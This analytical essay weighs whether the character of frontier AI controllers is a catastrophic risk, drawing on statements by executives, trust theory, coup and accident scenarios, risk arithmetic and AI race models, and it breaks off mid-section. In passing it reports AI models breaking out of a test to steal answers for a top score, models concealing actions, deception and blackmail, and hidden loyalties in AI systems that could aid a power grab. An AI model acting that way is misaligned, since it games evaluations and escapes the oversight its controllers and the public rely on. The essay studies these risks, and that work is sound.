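# Is the trustworthiness of the people who control AI a catastrophic risk in itself?

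## The claim and how it could be tested

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. A controller is a person or body with the power to decide how a developer trains or releases such a system, or how people use it. Many researchers, and some of the controllers themselves, think these systems could cause a catastrophe, such as deaths on a vast scale or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves. They disagree about how much of the danger comes from the controllers. Some think the character of a few executives and officials is a major source of risk in its own right, while others think competition and unsolved technical problems will decide the outcome, whoever is in charge.

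Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, raised this concern on 15 September 2026, on stage in San Francisco with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. He said the world was right to fear that some AI companies "could get too much power" and push their view of the world on everyone else (Constantin, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, 2026). In the same conversation he said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing" (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’*, 2026). His reasons were that it is the right thing and that people in the industry know how much is at stake.

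Sam Altman told his audience that it had reason to fear companies like his and, oddly, that it should also trust them. Some reports omitted that the fear was about the companies. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists*, for instance, had him saying that people were right to be afraid of AI in general.

Altman also said that developers should "slow down or stop" if safety work fell behind. On the same day, according to TMTPost's *Altman 对话 Benioff*, a Chinese account of the event, OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed a clause in a bill before the US House of Representatives that would require large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. When Altman was asked on an earlier occasion whether the world should trust him, he replied "You shouldn't", according to Fast Company Middle East, and pointed out that he held no shares with extra votes and that the board could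 fire him. (OpenAI's board did fire him in November 2023, but he was back within days.) That earlier answer relied on other people's power to check him, whereas his September 2026 appeal relies mostly on motives, which outsiders cannot see.

### Who the controllers are

Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk heads xAI, now also called SpaceXAI. The companies' owners have very different powers over these leaders. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes, so outside shareholders cannot remove him. Hassabis answers to Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI has taken billions from Microsoft and other investors, but a non-profit foundation appoints its directors. Anthropic has also taken billions, from investors including Amazon and Google, and a trust whose members own no shares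 can choose most of its directors. China also has frontier developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nvidia, headed by Jensen Huang, supplies much of the hardware used to develop AI.

Governments can forbid companies to release an AI system or demand access to it, so officials also control AI. In the week of Altman's appeal, President Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as LBC quoted him. That approach would still leave the problem of trustworthiness, because safety would depend on the president.

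### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that untrustworthy controllers are a catastrophic risk may mean any of three things.

The misuse claim is that a controller could deliberately use AI for bad ends. The extreme case is a power grab, in which a person or small group takes illegitimate and lasting control over a state or society. In a post of 14 September, which Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reproduced, Altman listed two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use an extremely powerful system to impose its view of the world on everyone else. The second is close to a power grab. In the misuse claim, the danger comes from the controller's lack of goodwill, and competence increases it because a competent controller is more likely to succeed.

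The accident claim doesn't require a controller to have bad aims. A dishonest or careless controller could let an accident happen, or could hide the signs that one was coming. Controllers know things about their systems that nobody else knows. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said "Take our word for it" about more capable models on the way, and for the moment his listeners had little choice but to do so. Huang's position also depends on trusting the company. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) reported that he regards safety as "an engineering problem" and sees no need for new laws, because a company that lacks confidence in a product should not release it. That is sensible advice for an honest company with good judgement, but it offers little protection against a company that has persuaded itself, or is willing to mislead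 others, that its product is safe.

The distrust claim is that governments, rivals or voters who do not believe the controllers may refuse agreements that would lower the risk. When Amodei called that month for the industry to slow down, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to entrench a "duopoly", according to Financial Express' *AI safety debate takes centre stage at Dreamforce*. Amodei said he wanted to set an example for the industry, and that this would not require giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Sacks's suspicion could help defeat the proposal even if he is wrong about the motive. The distrust claim could therefore be true of perfectly honest controllers, so it needs its own evidence.

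### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard vocabulary comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust is thus an attitude of the person who relies on someone, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person relied on, which the paper divides into three parts.

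- Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. It does not travel well: a superb engineer may be hopeless with customers.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who relies on you, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who relies on you finds acceptable. A man who follows the single principle of profit at any cost is consistent, but he does not have integrity in this sense unless those who depend on him accept that principle.

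In plainer words, these are competence, goodwill and honesty, though integrity covers more than telling the truth. Each comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can wreck a young employee's career, while an able and upright one may still put the company first when the employee confesses a mistake. Similarly, an executive who controls AI might feel real goodwill toward his staff, shareholders or country but not much toward the rest of humanity, which also bears the risk.

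Mayer and colleagues' model describes two people who work together, so applying it to the public and a company takes some care. It also concerns *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity, because perceptions produce trust, whereas the misuse and accident claims depend on the real qualities. But one of their propositions carries over rather well. They expect judgements of integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when a person has little first-hand experience of the other's goodwill and must rely on reports from third parties. Hardly anyone who depends on Amodei or Zuckerberg will ever get past that stage, so the public has to judge them by their records, by what colleagues say about them, and by whether their actions match their words.

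A person can be predictable without being trustworthy. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, his staff can predict him perfectly, and they will keep bad news to themselves. People can also cooperate with someone they distrust if outside controls will punish deceit or if their interests happen to coincide. This is why Altman's two answers differ so much. A board that can fire its chief executive, or an inspector who can see the records, reduces the need for trust, while an appeal to the speaker's sense of responsibility requires more of it.

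### The replacement test

Flawed people hold important posts everywhere, so calling untrustworthy controllers a major risk "in their own right" must mean more than that they have faults. The claim needs a comparison, which the replacement test provides. In this test, we imagine replacing a controller with a more trustworthy person, while the investors, rivals, laws and technical knowledge stay the same, and ask how much the risk changes.

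Let R(p, s) be the probability of a catastrophe when person p holds the post in situation s, and let q be someone more trustworthy than p. The part of the risk that depends on character is R(p, s) − R(q, s). Suppose the risk is 10% under p. If it would be 4% under q, the choice of person changes the risk by six percentage points and deserves a great deal of attention. If it would be 9.5% under q, reformers should focus on the situation instead.

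The opposing view is that the second pair of numbers is closer to the truth, because incentives would push anyone in the post the same way. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that the leaders fear a race they are also trying to win, and that the limits Amodei proposes depend on coordination across the industry. She takes this as an acknowledgement that concern for safety conflicts with commercial and geopolitical competition. Scientific American's opinion article on the events of 2023, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, goes further and describes Altman as subordinate to the financial interests that restored him to his post. Incentives could also favour safety. Zuckerberg has argued that companies have both the responsibility and the incentive to make their systems safe, according to Outlook India's *‘Right To Be Afraid’*.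 If incentives alone were enough to secure safety, the character of the person in charge would again matter little.

Altman's stated position implies that he would deny all this, at least for OpenAI. Financial Express reported that he criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if their rivals are, and that he said of the promise to be safe, "there should be no qualifier on that". An unconditional promise is useful only if the person who makes it can resist pressure to break it.

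The replacement test is harder to apply than it looks because appetites, which belong to the person, are easy to confuse with external rewards, which belong to the situation. In the same Fast Company Middle East piece, Altman said that he has enough money and wants an interesting life and "impact". If he were replaced, that wish would leave with him, but the investors' wish for a return would stay. Controllers also shape their own situations over time by choosing investors, lobbying legislators and writing company rules. A fair test therefore holds the incentives fixed on the day of the replacement and counts whatever the newcomer then does about them. A more trustworthy person might behave much better but lose the job within a year, so the gain would be short-lived.

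The most important difficulty is deciding how many people to replace. A single scrupulous chief executive who slows down may only let another developer take the lead. Replacing the heads of all the leading developers at once could have a very different result, because much of the pressure on each of them comes from what they expect the others to do. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the character of the whole group matters enormously, even if that of any one controller matters little.

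Character and incentives interact, so the risk can't be divided into a share for each. For example, harm may occur only when a careless executive has a weak regulator. Either a more careful executive or a stricter regulator would then remove most of the danger, and it would be a mistake to ask which of the two failings was the "real" cause.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can run the replacement test as an experiment, so the evidence will be indirect. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds you should give it afterwards. Suppose a trustworthy executive in Altman's position would appeal for trust as he did 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time. The ratio is then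 about 1.06, so someone who was 50% confident that Altman is trustworthy should become about 51% confident after hearing his appeal. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would raise that confidence from 50% to about 91%. Accusations can be weak evidence for the same reason, since a rival who gains by calling a competitor dishonest might well do so whether or not it is true.

The misuse and accident claims would gain support from cases in which controllers under similar pressure acted very differently on a matter of safety, or in which a company's conduct changed under a new leader while its market stayed the same. Documents or sworn evidence that a controller had deceived the people meant to check him would also help, especially if the truth would have changed a decision about a dangerous system. A lie about something else is weaker evidence, because it casts doubt on the person's integrity but needs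 a further argument to connect it to a catastrophe. Studies of other fields are also relevant if they show that changing the leader changes the number of wars or fatal accidents.

The clearest evidence against these two claims would be that companies whose heads differ widely in character and reputation drop the same promises at the same moments, when competition tightens. Accidents would count against the accident claim if they were caused by technical faults that an honest and competent person would also have missed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, and according to TMTPost, Altman conceded that his team had never taught the models not to break out and steal answers in pursuit of a top score. To judge whether this incident counts against the claim, one would need to know whether a more careful controller would have foreseen it. Formal models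 in which developers with varying degrees of goodwill all end up cutting the same corners would also count against the claims, to the extent that their assumptions fit the industry.

The distrust claim would gain support if governments or companies rejected terms they otherwise found acceptable because they did not believe the people proposing them. It would lose support if parties that deeply distrusted one another still reached agreements by relying on inspection, or if talks failed over conflicts of interest that trust would not have resolved.

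## Arguments about how a leader's character could lead to catastrophe

As far as outsiders know, no head of a frontier developer has tried to take over a country. The misuse claim therefore rests on an argument about what has stopped ambitious people until now and whether AI would remove that obstacle.

### The deliberate path

Anyone who wants to seize a state needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process decrees, and technicians have to keep the power stations running. Any of them may refuse, and sometimes enough do that the attempt fails. When hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power in August 1991, troops they had relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

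Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a leader's need for human helpers. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader can replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey. Amodei similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel most people will be. He particularly feared having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

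Replacing the workforce would be no use to a plotter if the new systems answered to somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also worry about secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. No defence ministry would knowingly buy a system that took its orders from the head of the company that made it, but a ministry might buy one whose loyalty was hidden and then depend on it for years. Fewer people would have to be in on this plot than on a conventional one. The number could fall further if AI systems did most of the work of training their successors, because a system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has built such a system. (Owners have changed how their deployed models answer questions, but users can often notice that.)

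The other factor is exclusive access to the strongest models. If only a few people in a company or government can use a model that is far better than any other at strategy or at breaking into computers, nobody outside the group has an equally good model to detect what they are doing or defend against it. Ambition and secrecy could create this gap, but so could caution, because a company that withholds a dangerous model for good reasons leaves its own staff as the only people who can use it.

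If AI replaces the people a leader would need to seize power, his character matters more than it used to, even if he is no more likely to want that power. A would-be dictator in 1991 had to overcome the consciences of thousands of other people. With AI in their place, more depends on his own conscience. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a power grab, as soldiers once did, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend this. But whoever controls a company decides what it trains its systems to refuse, so the protection depends on how well outsiders can check the training.

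The argument shows how a power grab could become easier, but it falls well short of showing that one is likely. It assumes that AI can replace much of an army or a civil service, and that whoever controls the AI has so large a lead that rivals and other governments cannot respond in time. It also applies better to a head of government than to the head of a company, who starts without an army.

Amodei's ranking of the actors who might use AI to seize power reflects that difference. From most to least severe, he listed the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", but pointed out that the companies control data centres, train the models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. They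 lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. He still thought a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers.

Amodei also doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could cope with such companies. He suggested that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda.

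As an AI executive, Amodei has little to gain by calling his own industry a threat, so his statement is better evidence than the same words from a competitor would be. He also risked little by making it, since he accused no particular company and put governments ahead of firms like his. More importantly, all the reasons he lists concern the position rather than the person in it. Anyone running Anthropic, however virtuous, would control the same data centres. His statement therefore supports the view that the position is dangerous, but leaves open how much the danger depends on who holds it.

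### The negligent path

The accident claim could come true if one person disabled a safeguard that had worked. Suppose some of a company's staff test a new model and find that it occasionally conceals what it is doing. The chief executive learns of this a week before the planned release. He may leave it out of his report to the board, so that the directors approve a release they would have stopped. He may overrule the staff who want another month of tests. Or he may pass the warning on but describe it as a theoretical worry that every new model raises.

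Disasters of this general kind have happened in organisations that had no bad aims and no close competitor. The space race had largely died down by January 1986, when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board. Engineers at the firm that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the advice. Three months later, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at the state-run Chernobyl power station, and the reactor exploded. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure let anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

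These cases are evidence that competition between companies doesn't explain all carelessness, but they are weaker evidence about character. NASA had no rival to beat in 1986, but it was anxious to keep up its pace of launches, and a different manager would have faced the same schedule.

Some accidents also have very little to do with anybody's honesty. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in sufficiently complex systems, small faults will combine in ways that nobody can foresee. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag happened to cover the lights that would have shown the operators that a valve was closed. A more honest chief executive would not have prevented a similar accident at OpenAI. While tidying some code, researchers there accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually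 explicit text instead of helpful text.

A leader has much more influence over what happens after the slip. Organisations that run aircraft carriers or air traffic control with very few disasters tend to look for small failures and study them, and their staff can report a mistake without fearing for their jobs. A leader can ruin these practices fairly quickly. If an executive sidelines one engineer for delaying a release, the next may keep quiet, and the executive can then truthfully tell the board that nobody has raised a concern.

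Good intentions offer little protection. An executive who sincerely believes that the world is safer with his company in the lead has a reason to discount any finding that would make it lose that lead, and he can do so without deceiving anyone but himself. His staff might correct him. But in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt is sceptical that ordinary employees could change Anthropic's high-stakes decisions by pressuring its leaders. He thinks empirical evidence might change the leaders' minds. He says that how you feel about this depends a lot on how far you trust them to decide well.

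### How the risks multiply

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only to show how the parts of the argument fit together. Take the deliberate path first. Let *m* be the chance that a controller comes to have the means to seize power, *w* the chance that he is willing to use them if he has them, and *f* the chance that the checks on him fail if he tries. The chance that he succeeds is

r = m × w × f.

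If *m* is 40%, *w* is 10% and *f* is 50%, then *r* is 2%. If there are five such controllers and their risks are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

| Change to the example | Risk from each controller | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 9.6% |
| All five are half as willing | 1% | 4.9% |
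| Checks on all five fail half as often | 1% | 4.9% |
| One of the five poses no risk at all | 0% for him, 2% for the others | 7.8% |
| One of the five is five times as willing | 10% for him, 2% for the others | 17.0% |

Character enters most obviously through *w*. Better checks do exactly as much good in this example as better people, but outsiders can inspect a check, whereas they have to guess at willingness. The last two rows also bear on the question of how many people to replace in the replacement test. Swapping one ordinary controller for a saint barely helps, while swapping him for someone much worse nearly doubles the danger. If the example is at all like the real world, then it is more urgent to keep the worst candidates out than to find an exceptionally good one. (Whether people with harmful traits are especially likely to reach such posts is an empirical matter.)

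A controller's character can also change the other two factors. An ambitious man may fill his board with friends or arrange sole use of the best models for himself. Suppose he is twice as willing as the others, so his *w* is 20%. This alone would raise his risk from 2% to 4%. If he has also weakened the checks on himself, so that they fail 75% of the time, his risk rises to 6%. Counting the weak checks as part of his situation would underestimate how much of the risk is due to him.

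The assumption of independence is doubtful, since the five controllers face the same investors, laws and political crises. If each controller's risk stays at 2%, this link makes the chance that at least one succeeds smaller than it would be if the risks were independent. In the extreme case, where either all five succeed or none does, the chance is just 2%. In a less extreme case, there is a 20% chance of a crisis in which each controller's risk is 10%, and no risk otherwise. Each controller's overall risk is still 2%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 8.2%. But that chance rises to 41% once the crisis has begun, so the average greatly understates the danger in a crisis year.

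The controllers may also affect one another directly, which would change the 2% figure. If each becomes twice as willing to grab power because he fears a rival will do it first, each one's risk rises to 4% and the total to 18.5%. If the rivals watch one another closely and would resist a power grab, the checks fail less often and the total falls.

The risk from a negligent leader grows mainly through repetition, because he makes decisions about safety far more often than he gets a chance to seize a country. If a careless executive had a 1% chance of letting a disastrous fault through at each major release, he would have about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in twenty releases.

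### If nobody can control the system

All of these calculations assume that an AI system does roughly what its controller wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods do not produce systems that do what their operators intend. At Chernobyl, physicists understood the reactor, and the operators had safety manuals that they neglected. On their view, AI engineers have no such manual and will not get the trial and error they would need to write one. They therefore think it makes no difference whether good or bad people build the system, because it would not pick up its preferences from the people around it.

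Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a controller has little power to prevent the disaster. Another supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. It adds that if OpenAI did close, some other company or country would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide halt that does not depend on any executive's consent.

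Their objection fits easily into the replacement test. Let *u* be the chance that nobody could control the system, and suppose that catastrophe then follows whoever is in charge. Let r(p) and r(q) be the risks in the remaining cases under the present controller and a more trustworthy one. The part of the risk that depends on character is then

R(p, s) − R(q, s) = (1 − u) × [r(p) − r(q)].

Suppose that a leader of better character would lower the risk by six percentage points if the system were controllable. If *u*, the probability that the system is uncontrollable, is 95%, choosing that leader lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 points if *u* is 20%. So if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about *u*, they are also right that character hardly matters.

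That is a demanding condition. Amodei agrees that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviour that developers have seen. He regards a takeover by AI as a real risk, but doesn't think theory shows it to be inevitable or even probable. He thinks that people who do not build these systems underestimate how often tidy arguments about them turn out to be wrong. Amodei's business depends on his being right about this, which is a reason to check his argument but not to reject it. Someone unsure which of them is right should give *u* a middling value, in which case much of the effect of a leader's character remains.

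Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic problem is the power that superintelligence will confer, whether or not the system escapes control. If he is right, each technical advance that lowers *u* makes it more important who is in charge.

Character may matter even if *u* is high, because a controller might be able to affect what an uncontrollable system does, which the formula assumes is impossible. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter pointed out that someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. A system with aims of its own could then keep that power for itself. A leader who did not want to seize power would be less likely to give it the opportunity. A controller could also make a halt a little easier to arrange by supporting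 it, or harder by lobbying against it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Altman "might make things worse if he tries".

They do consider character when they give practical advice. On the same page they say that the executives of the top companies, as of 2025, do not seem honest or rule-abiding enough for deals with them to be feasible, and they allege that the executives lie to the public. They make a partial exception for Hassabis, the only head of a leading company they have seen consistently keep his word, though they have low confidence in this judgement. By contrast, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". The executives' honesty affects whether governments can rely on what they say, even if it would not affect how a superintelligence behaved.

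### Willingness to give up power

One commenter who replied to Greenblatt accepted that character matters but argued that observers make too much of AI leaders' ultimate values, meaning the kind of world they would like to create. In the commenter's view, those values matter mainly if one leader wins outright and has no competitors left. Until then, the important trait is how readily a leader gives up a chance of more power to improve safety or share the benefits. At almost every stage, a developer can gain power by sacrificing some safety, and a leader who wants to cure every disease can be as eager to make that trade as one who wants to be rich.

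A leader's record is most informative where he has to choose between safety and power, for instance between accepting a delay and keeping the lead. Many safety measures, such as publishing good safety research, don't reduce a company's power, so an ambitious leader may happily take all of them, and they are weak evidence of his character.

The commenter applied the rule to Anthropic. Partly because of its focus on automating AI research, the commenter suspected that its leaders would readily take dangerous steps to gain power, probably for the sake of values the commenter mostly shared. The commenter had come to trust Google DeepMind slightly more, partly because Google already has all the money and computing power it needs. Amodei explains Anthropic's choices differently. He says that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that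 Anthropic has looked for a middle way between that and recklessness. Greenblatt guesses that LessWrong's users are too pessimistic about the intentions of Anthropic's leaders, and that Anthropic's employees tend to be too optimistic about the decisions those leaders will make.

This argument is a weak objection to the importance of trustworthiness, because willingness to give up power is itself a character trait and is roughly what *w* measures. It works better as advice about which trait to study, but even then it separates values from the pursuit of power too sharply. A leader's beliefs about the good help determine how much power he thinks he needs, and a leader convinced that his rivals would ruin the world has a strong reason never to yield to them. Judgement matters too, since a leader who gives up power to the wrong successor may do more harm than one who keeps it. Ultimate values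 matter most in the case the commenter sets aside, in which one leader has won and can no longer be corrected. That case may be improbable, but in it the leader's values could shape the world for a very long time.

### Dependence on anyone's goodwill

Suppose the person who controls AI passes every test so far: he is honest, careful and happy to give up power when he should. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, defends a theory of freedom on which something would still be wrong. He calls the theory republican after the Roman republic, whose citizens contrasted a free person with a slave. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit explained the idea through the Roman image of a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably, but he is still unfree because he has a master.

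In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Isaiah Berlin had compared free choice to having several doors open in front of you. Pettit replies that even if all the doors are open, there may be a doorkeeper who could shut any of them whenever he liked, in which case you walk through only because he allows it.

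According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, another agent dominates you in a choice if he has the power to interfere with it more or less at will, whether or not he ever does. He interferes if he removes an option, replaces it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresents it to you, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions, but kindly lets her speak, still dominates her, even if she doesn't know he has this power. If she finds out years later, she learns that she was less free than she thought.

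Others have applied the theory to AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI gives technology executives the power to influence elections, and that governments struggle to hold them to account because their companies are multinational and move so quickly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a superintelligence that wished us well would enslave us if it could interfere in our choices without regard to our interests.

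On this view the replacement test is misdirected, because replacing a controller with a better person leaves the power where it was and so does not change the domination at all. The argument also has some force for people who care only about catastrophe. If a lasting loss of people's ability to govern themselves can be a catastrophe, then rule by a benevolent controller with permanent and unchecked power would already be one, though his good character would make it more pleasant.

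Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, was responding to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own regulation. Amodei's concern, he argues, "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and has not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf compares a company's invited outside evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he proposes holding companies liable when their products hack websites, with penalties large enough that the companies would choose to slow down.

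Karpf's argument resembles Pettit's, but unlike Pettit's it depends on the prediction that good intentions will give way to money. If Amodei governed Anthropic impeccably for thirty years, Karpf's prediction would have failed, but a republican could still complain that everyone had depended on Amodei's restraint. Karpf's essay is therefore an argument about incentives, and it is only as strong as the evidence that incentives override character.

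Karpf is also somewhat unfair to Amodei in describing him as believing that we should trust the industry to regulate itself. In January Amodei wrote that government action would be necessary to some extent, and that AI companies "should be carefully watched". But he wants rules that impose as little burden as possible, and Karpf thinks the rules he favours all happen to suit Anthropic. Amodei says he has kept advocating regulation even when people accused him of trying to capture the regulators. The two disagree about how harsh the rules should be and who should write them.

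The best reply to the republican argument is that domination and the risk of catastrophe are different things. Two leaders with the same power over AI dominate us equally, but one may be someone who would never abuse that power and the other someone who would use it to kill many people. Anyone estimating the probability of mass death therefore needs to know which kind of leader is in control. We also need to know this while checks on leaders are being built, because people already depend on those who control AI and will continue to until legislators have passed laws and found competent inspectors. The inspectors will have power too, so someone will also have to check them.

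Character matters more in Pettit's theory than the image of the kindly master suggests. Pettit says people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and the law need not provide all of that security. Social norms and the prospect of being slighted or ostracised may be enough to stop a powerful person from using some of his powers. But ostracism only deters someone who minds it, so a controller who did not care what anyone thought of him, or who could use AI to replace everyone whose good opinion he needed, would have to face stricter laws than one who minded being ostracised.

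## Models of how competition affects developers' promises

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that would both like to slow down might keep going anyway. Mathematical models of AI races usually assume that all the competitors are alike. If a race in such a model still ends badly, incentives can cause a disaster even when no competitor is worse than the others.

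### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

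A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is also 1, and both must choose *s* before they learn how capable anyone is. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth *s* on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. Each team therefore gains by lowering its safety as long as *s* is above ½. Both stop at ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better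 by changing only its own choice. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster in this version is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. They draw the results as graphs. Their formulas give these figures when µ is 1:

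| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every column of the table. In a case the table doesn't cover, where skill matters enough and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies is dangerous, because the companies spend more of it on speed and less on safety. In a large enough market, they race even though each expects to be worse off once artificial general intelligence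 (AGI), AI that matches people in every area, is achieved.

More surprisingly, information reduces safety. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has to settle for a moderate level of caution.

Character matters in this model even though nobody in it is careless or wicked, because *e* describes what the teams want. Halving it cuts the risk from 50% to zero when there are two teams and nobody's capability is known. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their rules also work for an unequal pair. Suppose a team with no enmity races a team with an enmity of 1, again with µ at 1 and nobody's capability known. The friendly team takes every precaution. The hostile team can then skip fewer precautions and still be likely to win, so it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two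 races in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. So in this model, replacing one controller greatly reduces the risk, even though the other one usually wins.

This result depends on what enmity stands for. The head of a company may hate a rival or expect it to do something terrible with AI, and a new head might do neither. But to the extent that enmity reflects the investors' stake in winning, replacing the head would not remove it.

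### When both sides would rather pause

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a developer than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper models two states, though much of the reasoning applies to companies. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure in light of surveys of AI researchers.

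Four parameters describe the situation. The capability gap is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses a safe race gets 1 − *W*. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1, so a *C* of 3 means that the catastrophe is three times as bad as the win is good. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can overturn a lead. If *s* is a state's own safety level and *s′* its rival's, its expected payoff is

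P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*].

Depending on the parameters, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

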